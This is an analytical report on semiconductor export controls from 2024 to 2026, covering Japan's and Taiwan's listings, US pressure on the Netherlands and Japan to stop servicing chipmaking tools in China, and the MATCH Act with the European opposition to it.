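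On the day the reform took effect, METI began applying a longer End User List. The list grew by 87 organisations to 835, partly because METI added organisations over conventional weapons for the first time.

The official announcement does not break the 87 down by country, but the list's entry numbers allow a rough estimate. Kyoto University (2025) publishes an extract of the universities on the list with their original entry numbers, which run country by country. Since the university's February extract, the section between two Chinese universities, Beijing Institute of Technology and the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, has grown by 13 entries. The entries ahead of Pakistan's universities, which include those for China and ten other countries and regions, have grown by 40. Unless another country's section shrank, mainland China's net increase was at most 40, less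 than half of the 87, and probably at least a dozen.

The same extracts show that, with the new conventional-weapons category, the number of Chinese universities on the list rose from seven to nine, and six of the original seven gained a conventional-weapons label. One of the two added universities, Nanjing University of Science and Technology, is listed only for conventional weapons.

### The programmable-chip control

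Japan's last measure of the year, a cabinet order issued on 14 November, extended the control list to some equipment containing field-programmable logic devices, which are chips that users can reconfigure after manufacture. Japan already controlled the more capable chips when sold on their own, but companies could avoid the control by building them into larger products. Since 14 February 2026, modules, assemblies and equipment that contain these chips have also needed a licence if they exceed thresholds based on how much logic the user can configure. The rule applies to all destinations.

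Hamamoto notes that the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had not agreed on this control and calls it characteristically Japanese. The government issued it almost ten months into Trump's term, so it is better evidence than the January items of what Tokyo was prepared to do while he was president. But it is weaker evidence of alignment, because it closed a gap in Japan's own rules and there is no sign that Washington had asked for it.

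Japan has kept all these measures. As of 6 November 2026, Hamamoto had found no new amendment changing them. In October, however, METI opened a consultation on a further package that would reword an entry on oscilloscopes, among other changes.

### China's response

China's Ministry of Commerce objected on the day METI published the January proposal. It accused unnamed countries of stretching the idea of national security to suppress Chinese industry, warned of harm to supply chains and reserved the right to take countermeasures. According to Evertiq's *Japan chip curbs*, the ministry also urged Japan to "promptly correct these measures". It protested again on 29 September, when METI announced the longer End User List. China Daily's *China opposes inclusion of Chinese companies on Japan's export control list* (2025) reported the ministry's complaint that the listings had no factual basis.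 The article also reported that METI had removed two Chinese companies from the list.

These statements show that Beijing saw the measures as unfriendly. They are poor evidence of how restrictive the measures were, because the ministry objected in similar terms to a rule on advanced chipmaking equipment and to a list that still allows many exports.

China later imposed serious trade restrictions on Japan, but over a different dispute. On 6 January 2026 it banned exports of dual-use goods to Japanese military users and for military purposes, and the next day it opened an anti-dumping investigation into Japanese dichlorosilane, a chemical used in chipmaking. *中国による軍民両用品の対日輸出規制の概要と日本企業への影響、今後のさらなる展開に関する一考察* (中川, 横井 and 唐沢, 2026), by three lawyers at a Tokyo firm, traces the export ban to Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks on 7 November 2025 about a possible conflict over Taiwan. In February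 China put 20 Japanese organisations on its export control list and another 20 on a watch list (Xinhua, 2026). It said that those on the control list helped to strengthen Japan's military. The restrictions may make Tokyo more cautious about future chip controls, but China did not present them as punishment for the existing ones.

### Taiwan's listing of Huawei and SMIC

Taiwan tightened its controls in June 2025 by adding Huawei and SMIC to its export control list. Taiwanese companies must get government approval before they ship goods to any organisation on the list. These additions are more directly relevant to chips than anything known about Japan's additions, because Huawei designs AI chips and SMIC makes them.

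Taiwan's listing of Huawei and SMIC changed less in practice than it might appear, because American law already covered much of this trade. TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei in 2020 under the foreign direct product rule. CISTEC's *米国が一段と強化した対中半導体関連規制（第3弾）を発表（24.12.31施行）* (2025) notes that SMIC was among the companies that received the Footnote 5 designation in December 2024. Taiwan is not among the 33 countries that BIS exempts, so a company there already needed an American licence to send SMIC most types of advanced chipmaking equipment. The listing gave Taiwan's officials a legal basis for stopping shipments, including those of goods with no American connection.

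Taiwan listed Huawei and SMIC nearly five months into Trump's term, so the Biden administration's timetable is a less likely explanation for that move than for Japan's January items. The timing does not show whether Washington asked for the listing, and Taiwan has its own security reasons for restricting Chinese technology companies. In July China put Taiwanese companies on its export control list, the first companies on it from outside the United States, according to CISTEC's *防衛関連等の米国企業3社を輸出管理規制ユーザーリストに追加* (2025). China may have been responding to Taiwan's listing, but the sequence of events does not establish this.

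## The US request to stop servicing machines in China

The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2025 applied mainly to machines that Chinese factories had not yet bought. Washington also wanted both governments to stop their companies from maintaining the machines already there. It first asked in early 2024, under Biden, and asked again under Trump. ASML and Tokyo Electron were still servicing advanced Chinese factories in the summer of 2025. American officials had drafted a rule to stop them but never issued it.

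### What a factory loses without servicing

Chipmaking machines wear out and drift out of adjustment. In a lithography machine, the laser weakens with use, and the parts that position the wafer need regular calibration to keep the layers aligned. In an etching machine, the plasma that cuts patterns into the wafer also erodes the inside of the chamber, so the factory has to keep replacing parts. The manufacturer sells these parts, sends engineers to trace faults that the factory's staff cannot fix, and issues software updates that keep the machine working to specification.

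Chinese factories can do the simpler work themselves. Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, said in March 2024 that there was "no point" in trying to restrict routine servicing, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Pushing Allies to Stop Servicing Advanced Chip Tools in China*. He wanted foreign toolmakers to stop work on certain key components, which he did not name. Lenses and lasers are likely candidates. Sterling (2024) wrote in *Why maintaining ASML equipment is the new front in US-China chip war* that a Chinese factory could repair some of the thousands of parts in an ASML machine, or take them from another machine, but had no known alternative source for the specialised lenses and lasers.

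Nobody knows how fast output would fall, because nobody has tried to run an advanced ASML machine without the company's help. Paul Triolo, an American specialist on China's chip industry, told Sterling that he expected output to decline over weeks or months if a factory lost support for one immersion DUV machine. He also pointed out that Chinese companies had generally found ways around US restrictions. In August 2024 Bloomberg reported that some machines could become inoperable as soon as 2025, but gave no basis for the estimate.

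These estimates are consistent if a machine loses accuracy well before it stops working. SMIC would notice the loss early, because its multi-pass printing depends on accurate alignment. Factories making older types of chips could probably tolerate a less accurate machine for longer.

The closest thing to a test of a servicing ban began in October 2022, when American toolmakers had to stop supporting advanced chip production in China unless they had a licence. The next year Huawei released the Mate 60, a phone with a relatively advanced processor made in China. *The U.S. reportedly wants the Netherlands to stop fixing advanced chipmaking tools* (Lim, 2024) reports that some analysts thought the processor's maker had used one of ASML's DUV machines. Losing American support had therefore not stopped advanced production. A Dutch ban might do more damage, because a factory can replace many American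 machines with Japanese ones but has no comparable substitute for ASML's.

Some critics think a servicing ban would help China in the long run. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), an essay by a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in the field, estimates that China has about 350 immersion machines. If ASML had to stop servicing them, the engineer argues, a Chinese toolmaker could take over, copy the machines part by part and collect performance data that even the factories running them cannot see today. ASML uses this data to improve its designs, so a Chinese competitor could use it to learn how to build such machines.

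This prediction and Triolo's could both be right, because output could fall for a year or two while Chinese engineers learned from the abandoned machines. But Chinese companies can already take apart a machine they own. A ban would remove one reason not to, the risk of losing ASML's support, though the factories would still need their machines for production. The engineer's argument therefore depends heavily on how much the data is worth, which outsiders cannot easily judge.

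A broad ban would also affect products unrelated to AI. CSIS's 2026 commentary *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that an abrupt end to ASML's sales or servicing would reduce output at CXMT and YMTC, China's two main memory chip makers. That would raise memory prices worldwide during a severe shortage.

### American and Dutch rules on servicing

The American restriction covers the factory's future production, so it applies even to machines that Applied Materials, Lam Research or KLA sold there legally years ago. Their foreign competitors face no such restriction. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, a July 2025 research note, listed ASML and Tokyo Electron's continued servicing of SMIC's machines among the loopholes that Washington had been slow to close.

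ASML needs Dutch permission for much of this work. In September 2024 the Dutch foreign ministry said the company must have a licence to send spare parts and software updates for any machine on the control list, including machines it sold before they were listed (Reuters, *ASML needs licence to service some equipment in China, Dutch government says*, 2024). Much of ASML's older equipment in China is not on the list, so the company can maintain it without a licence.

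The Dutch government could therefore have stopped most serious repairs to immersion machines by refusing licences for parts and software, without passing a new law or declaring a ban. Its limited legal powers over services are a poor explanation for why it did not. Legal limits may explain more in Japan, whose powers over services are narrower.

CSIS goes further, stating that neither country can impose controls beyond those agreed in the Wassenaar Arrangement. That claim is hard to reconcile with the equipment lists both governments adopted in 2023, and with Japan's decision in November 2025 to control, without Wassenaar agreement, products containing programmable chips.

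### The allies ask for time

The Biden administration began pressing allies in early March 2024, when, according to Lim, it asked Japan to expand its controls on chipmaking equipment. On 27 March Estevez confirmed publicly that he wanted allied companies to stop certain work under contracts signed before the United States updated its own controls in October 2023, and he expected to succeed.

He met Dutch officials in the Netherlands on 8 April, and they told him it was too early for new measures because they wanted to see what the recent sales restrictions achieved. Japan was also resisting further steps, including an American request to limit exports of some chipmaking chemicals. Bloomberg's *US Faces Pushback on More China Chip Curbs as Election Nears* (2024), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that both governments were uncertain who would win the US presidential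 election in November.

The Dutch government responded by delaying, and its foreign ministry said it would judge each licence application on its merits. Some observers expected the government to cooperate in practice. In *Dutch set to comply with US demands on China exports* (2024), Sterling predicted that officials would be slow to approve Chinese maintenance requests and quick to refuse them, partly because China was supporting Russia during its war in Ukraine.

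ASML's licences to service machines for most of its Chinese customers were due to expire on 31 December 2024. In August, Bloomberg reported that Dutch Prime Minister Schoof's government would probably not renew some of the licences for servicing and spare parts. People familiar with the matter expected the decision to cover ASML's best DUV machines.

American pressure had grown by then. A senior Biden official told Bloomberg that Washington had raised the possibility of using the FDPR against allies that did not align their controls. At a hearing in July, Senator Chris Van Hollen had asked a BIS official whether the agency would consider doing so. Export Compliance Daily (2024) quoted him as calling the rule "an escalatory measure" that might still secure the allies' cooperation.

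In its September explanation, the Dutch ministry indicated that the government planned no additional restrictions on servicing, but officials could still have let the licences lapse under the existing rules.

The US and Dutch governments apparently reached an understanding. *Trump team seeks to toughen Biden's chip controls over China* (Hawkins, Koc and Leonard, 2025) cites two senior Biden officials who said that they had a "handshake agreement" with The Hague to limit maintenance in China, and that the Dutch backed away after Trump won the election. The officials gave no date or terms, and they had an interest in presenting the deal as nearly done when they left office. Still, some kind of understanding is plausible, because the August report described the same policy, citing people who said they knew the Dutch government's plans.

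### The renewed request and the Dutch licences

Trump's officials took up the request quickly. In February 2025 Hawkins and colleagues reported that the officials had recently met their Dutch and Japanese counterparts about stopping ASML and Tokyo Electron engineers from maintaining equipment in China. The aim was to match the restrictions on American toolmakers. Estevez had described a narrower request in 2024, limited to key components and older contracts, so the allies may have been considering a larger demand than the one they had put off the year before.

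Both ministries declined to comment on the meetings, and neither government is known to have given a public answer later in the year. Their answers have to be inferred from what ASML and Tokyo Electron did afterward.

In March 2025 ASML said it would continue to provide maintenance in China. It also corrected reports that it would open a new repair centre there, such as Data Center Dynamics' *ASML plans new reuse and repair center in Beijing*. It would expand an existing centre instead, according to Pandaily's *ASML* (2025). ASML would have had little reason to expand the centre if it expected to lose most of its servicing licences, although the centre could also have handled older machines that need no licence.

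Other evidence concerns the controlled machines more directly. In July 2025 Rhodium Group wrote that ASML was servicing the machines SMIC used for advanced chips, which almost certainly include immersion models. In November 2026 JPMorgan analysts estimated how much revenue ASML would lose from servicing immersion machines in China if the MATCH Act passed, so ASML must still have been earning that revenue (Pascoe, 2026, *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%*). The Dutch government also told parliament that the bill could introduce a presumption against licences for maintaining machines already delivered, which suggests that Dutch policy had none.

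The Dutch government therefore probably renewed or replaced at least some of the licences due to expire in December 2024. It has not announced this, and it may have refused others. CSIS says that both allies have taken steps to restrict the supply and servicing of advanced Chinese factories, and that these steps were "often discreet", partly to avoid Chinese retaliation. It does not say what the steps were or when the governments took them.

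ASML reported that its sales of services and upgrades rose by 26.2 percent in 2025. This worldwide figure does not show how much servicing ASML did in China, and it rose partly because of upgrades to EUV machines, none of which are in China.

On the available evidence, the gap between American and allied servicing rules was about as wide in 2025 as it had been since 2022. American companies were already under the restriction, the allies did not adopt it, and ASML had held licences for most of its Chinese customers throughout 2024. If the account of the handshake is accurate, the Dutch dropped a planned tightening but did not loosen an existing control. The January 2025 order slightly tightened a related control by covering speed upgrades to listed lithography machines.

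### The draft rule to force a ban

According to Rhodium Group, by July 2025 BIS had prepared to use the FDPR to align Japan and the Netherlands, without their consent, with American restrictions on servicing equipment at advanced Chinese factories. The Biden administration had threatened the same measure in 2024.

Rhodium gives no details of the text. The FDPR covers foreign-made goods, so the rule would presumably have worked by controlling spare parts and software. If a replacement part for an ASML machine contained a chip made with American technology, for example, ASML could have needed a licence from Washington as well as The Hague. BIS would also have had to narrow the exemption it gave the Netherlands and Japan in December 2024.

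BIS did not issue the rule. Both countries were still on the list of exempt countries in December 2025, and in 2026 members of Congress were trying to end servicing through the MATCH Act. Rhodium Group wrote that Trump's trade war "threw cold water" on measures of this kind. In spring 2025, China answered American tariffs and chip restrictions by limiting exports of rare earths and magnets, which threatened factories around the world. The administration wanted those exports to resume, and in July it froze new export controls on China while it negotiated.

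The freeze does not fully explain why the servicing rule was held back, because the administration published at least one other broad measure affecting China during the talks. In September 2025, BIS issued the affiliates rule, which was also on Rhodium's list of pending drafts. It extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, though BIS later suspended it. The administration may have held back the servicing rule because it would also have meant a direct confrontation with two allies, but no official has publicly given that reason.

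### Why the allies did not act

Trump's tariffs cannot have caused the initial Dutch retreat. According to the Biden officials, the Dutch drew back after the November 2024 election, and ASML's old licences expired at the end of December, months before the April 2025 tariffs. The tariffs may have made the Dutch less willing to reconsider, but the important decisions probably came earlier.

The election itself is a more likely explanation. Frans-Paul van der Putten, of the Dutch think tank Clingendael, had told Sterling in April 2024 that if the American role in NATO shrank, Washington would probably lose some of its influence over technology exports to China. Schoof's government may also have wanted to know what the new administration would ask for before giving anything up. The December 2024 rule exempted exporters in the Netherlands and Japan without requiring either country to restrict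 servicing. That gave the allies less reason to fear the FDPR and may have made waiting easier.

Both governments had an ongoing commercial reason to resist the request. Estimates of ASML's potential losses differ widely because they measure different things. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives $1 billion to $1.5 billion as the usual figure for the service revenue at stake. If that figure is annual, it equals roughly 3 to 4 percent of ASML's 2025 sales. In JPMorgan's worst case, ASML would lose up to half of its revenue from servicing immersion machines in China. JPMorgan's larger estimate, a 10 percent cut in total revenue, covers the whole MATCH Act, including limits on new sales.

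ASML could also lose new orders under a servicing ban, since customers are less likely to buy a machine they may be unable to maintain. IO+ reports that up to $9 billion in Chinese sales could be at risk, but that figure also reflects the bill's ban on new deliveries. Sterling judged in 2024 that licence refusals would hurt ASML only gradually. There is no comparable estimate for Tokyo Electron. Its shares fell 4.4 percent after the February 2025 report of the American request, but the report also described other planned restrictions on China's chip industry.

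ASML stood to lose about as much business when the Dutch reportedly agreed to limit servicing as when they backed away, so commercial exposure can explain why the Dutch government hesitated for so long but not why it changed its mind after the election. Commercial exposure explains Japan's position better, since nobody has reported that Japan ever agreed. Hawkins and colleagues also write that the Biden administration gave up a plan to block CXMT from buying American technology because Japan opposed it, which supports the earlier DigiTimes report. Japan had therefore resisted at least one other American proposal before Trump returned.

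The Dutch also feared Chinese retaliation from the start. When the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, visited Beijing in March 2024, Xi Jinping warned him against cutting supply chains. The rare-earth restrictions a year later showed how much damage China could do and probably made a public servicing ban look riskier, but they came too late to explain the Dutch retreat. The Chinese decrees of 2026 also came too late. According to IO+, they threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. A ban would therefore be more dangerous for ASML today than in 2025, because it would have to stop work under existing maintenance contracts.

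From the spring of 2025, the main reason may have been that Washington stopped pressing the allies, who then had no need to refuse again. Besides the talks with Beijing, CSIS points to problems inside BIS, which cut back its staff's contacts with foreign governments and lost many of the experts who had negotiated earlier agreements. CSIS was describing BIS in 2026 and does not say exactly when the agency's capacity declined. But the kind of detailed work Estevez described, such as deciding which parts and repairs to restrict, would have been difficult without those experts.

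Most likely, the election led the Dutch to put off an agreement they had nearly made, Japan continued to avoid one, and the American talks with China then removed most of the pressure on both. If so, US trade policy mattered mainly by affecting Washington's own priorities, rather than by turning the allies against chip controls.

A few documents could test this account. The dates and lengths of the licences that ASML received around the end of 2024 would show whether the Dutch had decided before the tariffs, and whether they had granted short extensions to keep open the option of a later ban. The terms of the handshake would show whether Washington had offered something that the December exemption then gave the Dutch without asking for anything in return. Records of official meetings after April 2025 would be the most useful. Commercial exposure and fear of China would deserve more weight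 if American officials kept asking and the allies kept refusing, but if servicing disappeared from the agenda, it was Washington that had changed its position.

A renewed US request could provide similar evidence. In August, TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026) cited a Dutch news report that the US was preparing to press the Dutch government again. But the Dutch response will be hard to compare with the one in 2025, because the new demand covers nearly all of ASML's equipment sales to China as well as servicing.

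## Proposals to ban more equipment across all of China

Under a servicing ban, the machines China already has would gradually wear out. Some in Washington also wanted to stop every factory in China from buying more. In 2025 this idea was mostly confined to Congress. By December 2026 it was part of the MATCH Act, a bill that would give the Netherlands and Japan a deadline to match American equipment controls. Congressional leaders had by then agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill.

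### One machine, two factories

Since September 2024, ASML has needed a Dutch licence instead of an American one to sell an NXT:1980i, one of its older immersion DUV models, to a SMIC factory that makes 7-nanometre chips. Dutch officials can refuse the licence because of who the buyer is, but no published rule requires them to.

The American restriction never covered a sale to a factory that makes older chips for cars and is on no American list. ASML still needs a Dutch licence for that sale and follows the same procedure, but officials may well decide differently. Japanese law applies to neither sale because the machine ships from the Netherlands. Nikon would need a licence from METI to sell its own immersion machine from Japan to either factory if the model met the specifications on Japan's control list. Otherwise, only the catch-all checks would apply, and those concern weapons.

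Etching machines are a different case because firms in two of the countries make them. Lam Research needs an American licence to sell a machine on the longer American list to a SMIC factory with a Footnote 5 designation, but generally needs no licence to sell it to the car-chip factory. Tokyo Electron can ship a similar machine from Japan to the SMIC factory without an American licence, and needs a Japanese one only if its model meets the specifications on Japan's list. The Dutch national list has no entry for etching machines.

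The current controls have two gaps. Washington restricts some factories more tightly than its allies do, and all three governments allow some sales to factories that nobody has singled out. A country-wide ban is meant to close the second gap. Officials would no longer have to work out what a factory is going to make, or whether a machine will stay where the seller delivered it. The ban would also block a good deal of ordinary trade. If Washington acted alone, the first gap would grow, since Lam would lose the car-chip factory's order as well and Tokyo Electron could take it.

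The term "country-wide" is a little misleading when applied to the Dutch, because their licence requirement already covers every buyer in China. In the MATCH Act, a country-wide control means a licence requirement together with a policy of refusing the licence, and the Dutch rules have no such policy. The Dutch government could ban machines already on its list without adding a new entry, but it would have to give up deciding case by case, which it has defended since 2023.

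### The proposals of 2025

The most prominent proposal came from the House Select Committee on China, which investigates competition with Beijing. On 7 October 2025 it published *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report on how Chinese factories were still buying large amounts of American, Dutch and Japanese equipment. The committee criticized the law itself and did not accuse any toolmaker of breaking it. It concluded that controls must cover all of China instead of individual companies, and must also cover components. It recommended that Washington bring allied controls into line with its own, widen the country-wide bans, and use the foreign direct product rule if the allies refused.

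Besides citing AI and weapons, the committee warned that China would come to dominate the market for older chips and make its economy resistant to future restrictions. That argument is harder for the Dutch to adopt, because they based their 2023 licence requirement on a clause of EU law about public security. A minister can use that clause to restrict a machine that helps to make military chips, but would struggle to justify using it to protect Western firms from competition in cheap chips.

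Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations think tank, also called for tighter controls on chipmaking tools and their components when he testified to a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee on 20 November.

Neither the committee nor a witness can negotiate with a foreign government, and the administration is not known to have formally asked the Netherlands or Japan for wider country-wide bans in 2025. Neither government is known to have answered such a request. The meetings reported in February 2025 were about servicing. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, states that talks with both countries had gone on at least since the Biden years, so a private request is possible. It also notes that Washington had made no substantive update to its own chip and equipment controls since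 December 2024 and had considered relaxing some of them. That would have made it hard for the administration to ask its allies to go further.

On the public record, nobody asked the allies to adopt the wider bans proposed in 2025, so the absence of those bans does not count as an allied refusal. American officials did make such a request on servicing.

### The terms of the MATCH Act

Members of both parties introduced the bill on 2 April 2026. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, led it in the House. According to FDD Action (2026), a group lobbying for the bill, Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, led the Senate version, and Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, was an early cosponsor. ChinaTalk found that the two versions were the same in substance, although the Senate version put more weight on incentives for allies.

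Under the first House text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), American agencies would have 60 days after the bill became law to list the equipment and the Chinese factories it covers. Meanwhile, they would press the governments of countries that make such equipment to adopt matching controls. By day 150, the agencies would have to certify to Congress that every one of those countries had done so, or name the ones that had not. They would then have to apply American controls directly to exports from any country they named.

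The bill gives the agencies two ways to do it. The first is to widen American jurisdiction by dropping the usual 25 percent threshold, so that the agencies could control any machine containing any controlled American content or a chip presumed to come from American technology. That would cover nearly everything ASML and Tokyo Electron sell. The second is to restrict what buyers may do with American components. ASML owns Cymer, an American company that makes the light sources in its DUV machines, so Washington could forbid the use of Cymer light sources in machines bound for China without claiming authority over the rest of the machine.

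The controls would not apply to existing factories in China that foreign companies own and run. Agencies could lift the American controls from a country once it had adopted its own, but would have to restore them if that country later weakened its rules. The law would expire after five years.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, along with several others on chip exports. Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026) described the vote as a sign of growing support in Congress for new restrictions, while the administration had held back from significant ones. By then Baumgartner had offered a substitute text, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), and further changes followed. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*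 reported that the sponsors removed some restrictions after allies and American technology companies objected, but kept a new country-wide restriction on ASML's immersion DUV machines.

In June, Baumgartner offered a softer version as an amendment to the House defence bill. A comparison of the first text with U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) shows how much had changed:

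| Term | Bill of April 2026 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 150 days, with one extension of up to 90 | 240 days, with one extension of up to 60 |
| Licence applications for covered sales | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at covered factories | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required |
| Equipment covered at a minimum | All immersion DUV machines, some etching and deposition tools, anything that already needs a licence for all of China; most of the longer American list unless agencies exclude it | The main American list of advanced equipment, plus immersion DUV machines |
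| Chinese companies covered | Advanced chip factories; SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei and Hua Hong; all Chinese toolmakers; affiliates and partners of these | Advanced chip factories; SMIC, CXMT and YMTC where American buyer or end-use controls already applied in January 2026; all Chinese toolmakers |

The change on servicing matters most to ASML, which could keep maintaining machines if it got permission. A presumption of denial also gives officials slightly more discretion than a policy of denial, though the difference has been small in American practice.

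The June text is more threatening to the allies in one respect, because it is more specific about method. The steps it lists include removing allied countries' existing exemptions from the American regulations. The Netherlands and Japan did not have to prove that their controls were equivalent to receive their exemption in December 2024, but under the amendment, exemption would depend on a finding that they were.

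Under the amendment, American controls would also return if an ally weakened its own controls "through licensing administration policies or practices", even if its published rules stayed the same. This would be awkward to enforce, because American officials would need to know about individual Dutch licences to tell whether the Dutch government was approving too many.

### The annual defence bill

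A bill on its own can wait years for a vote, so members of Congress try to attach measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy and has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item republished by Senator Banks's office, reported that the main package of changes to the Senate's defence bill would include the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips. Beijing objected within days, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

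The push grew stronger in November, largely for reasons unrelated to the allies. *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), a Reuters article in The Korea Times, reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, described a growing consensus on limiting chip exports after a spy scandal involving Nvidia, the American chip designer. Nvidia does not make chipmaking equipment, and nobody had accused the Dutch or the Japanese of anything new, but the MATCH Act benefited because it was in the same package.

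On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the package of chip measures for the defence bill. Politico considered this a significant endorsement, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it was the last approval the package needed from a committee leader. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.

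The final wording was still unpublished on 4 December. *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026), an article in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, cites people familiar with the talks who said that American officials would have to negotiate with allies before imposing controls, and that companies could service restricted machines with American permission. Both points match the June amendment. The deadline is less certain, because press reports in late November and early December still gave 150 days. Negotiators may have returned to the shorter period, or reporters may have been describing the April bill.

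### The Dutch and European objections

The Dutch government began lobbying against the MATCH Act in June. It mainly objects to the United States dictating Dutch policy. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", as reported in Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). His first aim was to get the act removed from the defence bill, because its inclusion there had made it much more likely to pass. Ten members of parliament proposed a motion asking the government to press the European Commission to publicly reject the act's reach over foreign companies.

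Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch when the EU's trade ministers met in Brussels on 30 November, according to a Politico report summarised in Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has its own interest, since the German firms Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML's optics and lasers. Xinhua is China's state news agency and has a reason to play up a quarrel between the United States and Europe, but the quarrel is almost certainly real. Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) and The Star's *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML’s China business* (2026) also covered the meeting. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said afterwards that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

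Šefčovič added that Europe's controls were effective and had no leakage. The bill's supporters would reply that even perfectly enforced rules can allow too much. They complain that ASML may lawfully do things in China that American toolmakers may not. Still, Šefčovič's remark fits what is known of Dutch policy. The EU was defending the controls it had, and he offered to deepen coordination with Washington "on an equal footing".

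Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, joined the meeting by video. Guancha's *美国想限制阿斯麦对华出口，欧盟不干了* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, relays Šefčovič's account that Greer agreed to further talks but stressed that the bill was Congress's. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reports that a senior European official described the White House's position in the same way. ChinaTalk had anticipated a similar pattern in American dealings with China, in which a president who can blame Congress may escape part of the retaliation. The allies could conclude that if the administration cannot or will not stop the bill, they can rely less on its negotiators' promises.

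Europe's threats remained vague. Sjoerdsma said he had discussed a joint European response with his colleagues and that they saw no need yet to settle on measures. Nicolas Forissier, the French trade minister, had suggested the week before that every EU trade instrument was available but that Europe would not act on impulse. His Irish counterpart shared the Dutch concerns, while a Polish deputy minister asked both sides to coordinate instead of threatening each other. Rob Jetten, the Dutch prime minister, planned to raise the matter with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

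In discussing how much a forced ban could damage the alliance, the newsletter ChinaTalk cites a dispute from 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop American companies and their European subsidiaries from working on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions within months. ChinaTalk argues that the MATCH Act is less likely to end that way because Reagan hardly consulted anyone, whereas Washington has been negotiating over chip equipment for years. The pipeline also mattered to Europe's energy security, while a ban on chipmaking equipment would mainly hurt particular companies.

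The second point is weaker than it looks. The Dutch cabinet treats ASML's technology as a "control point" for the country's security, and Sjoerdsma called the bill a matter of national interest. These views matter for predicting how the Dutch government will react, whether or not outsiders find them persuasive.

### Would a ban help Chinese toolmakers?

ASML itself has called the bill a bad idea that would speed up the development of Chinese equipment, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese technology site's summary of a DigiTimes report. The argument is that a Chinese factory has little reason to use a worse domestic machine while it can buy from ASML. Once it can't, it has to buy from the domestic maker, which in effect also gains a place to test its machines.

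ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 sales to come from China, so it would oppose the bill whether or not the argument were true. Ricketts, one of the bill's sponsors, counters that keeping advanced equipment out of China is necessary to stop it from building its own chip industry, 葉 reports. FDD Action argues that tighter rules on the best DUV machines, combined with an end to servicing, could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years.

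A better reply is in the bill's definitions. Beyond a fixed minimum list, both versions generally cover only equipment that no Chinese company yet produces in high volume with comparable capabilities. Both also treat every Chinese toolmaker as a restricted factory, which would make it hard for foreign suppliers to sell it the parts it needs to catch up. Kevin Wolf had pointed out the gap in controls on these parts to the Senate in 2023. The June text suggests some parts for officials to examine, including light sources, optics and lasers.

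The disagreement therefore depends on how long China would need to replace each kind of machine. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese etching and deposition tools are already at or near the level that advanced chips require, though Chinese firms could not quickly make enough of them. ASML's warning is plausible for these tools, but ASML does not sell them, and the loss would fall on Tokyo Electron and American toolmakers. In lithography, ASML's business, ChinaTalk sees no comparable Chinese machine and thinks that losing the Dutch ones might end advanced chipmaking in China for some years. A ban would bring Chinese lithography firms more customers and money, but they would still need years of work on lenses and light sources.

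None of these replies deals with the risk of stockpiling. Chinese factories would have at least 150 days' warning, and probably 240, in which to order as much as ASML could deliver, as they did before the 2023 controls took effect. The sponsors knew of this risk, since an agency that wanted to extend the April deadline would have had to report what it had done to prevent stockpiling. But the bill doesn't restrict allied sales during the waiting period.

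### A gap left open or trust already lost

In June 2026, the same month they were lobbying against the MATCH Act, the Dutch joined Pax Silica, a US-led declaration on securing the supply chains for chips and AI. Signing a declaration is far easier than refusing ASML's licences, so this is only modest evidence of goodwill. But a government that had given up on the United States as a partner in technology policy could easily have declined to sign. The following month, Chen and Tozzi (2026) argued in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* that Washington had to rally its partners to keep chipmaking equipment from China. Pax Silica suggests that Washington could still rally them for some purposes.

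The 2026 quarrel can be read as exposing a loss of trust that had built up under Trump in 2025. If the Biden officials' account is right, the Dutch were close to limiting maintenance through a private understanding in 2024. Their tone had clearly changed by 2026, when ministers were denouncing an American bill in the Dutch parliament and the foreign minister raised his objections to it while visiting Beijing.

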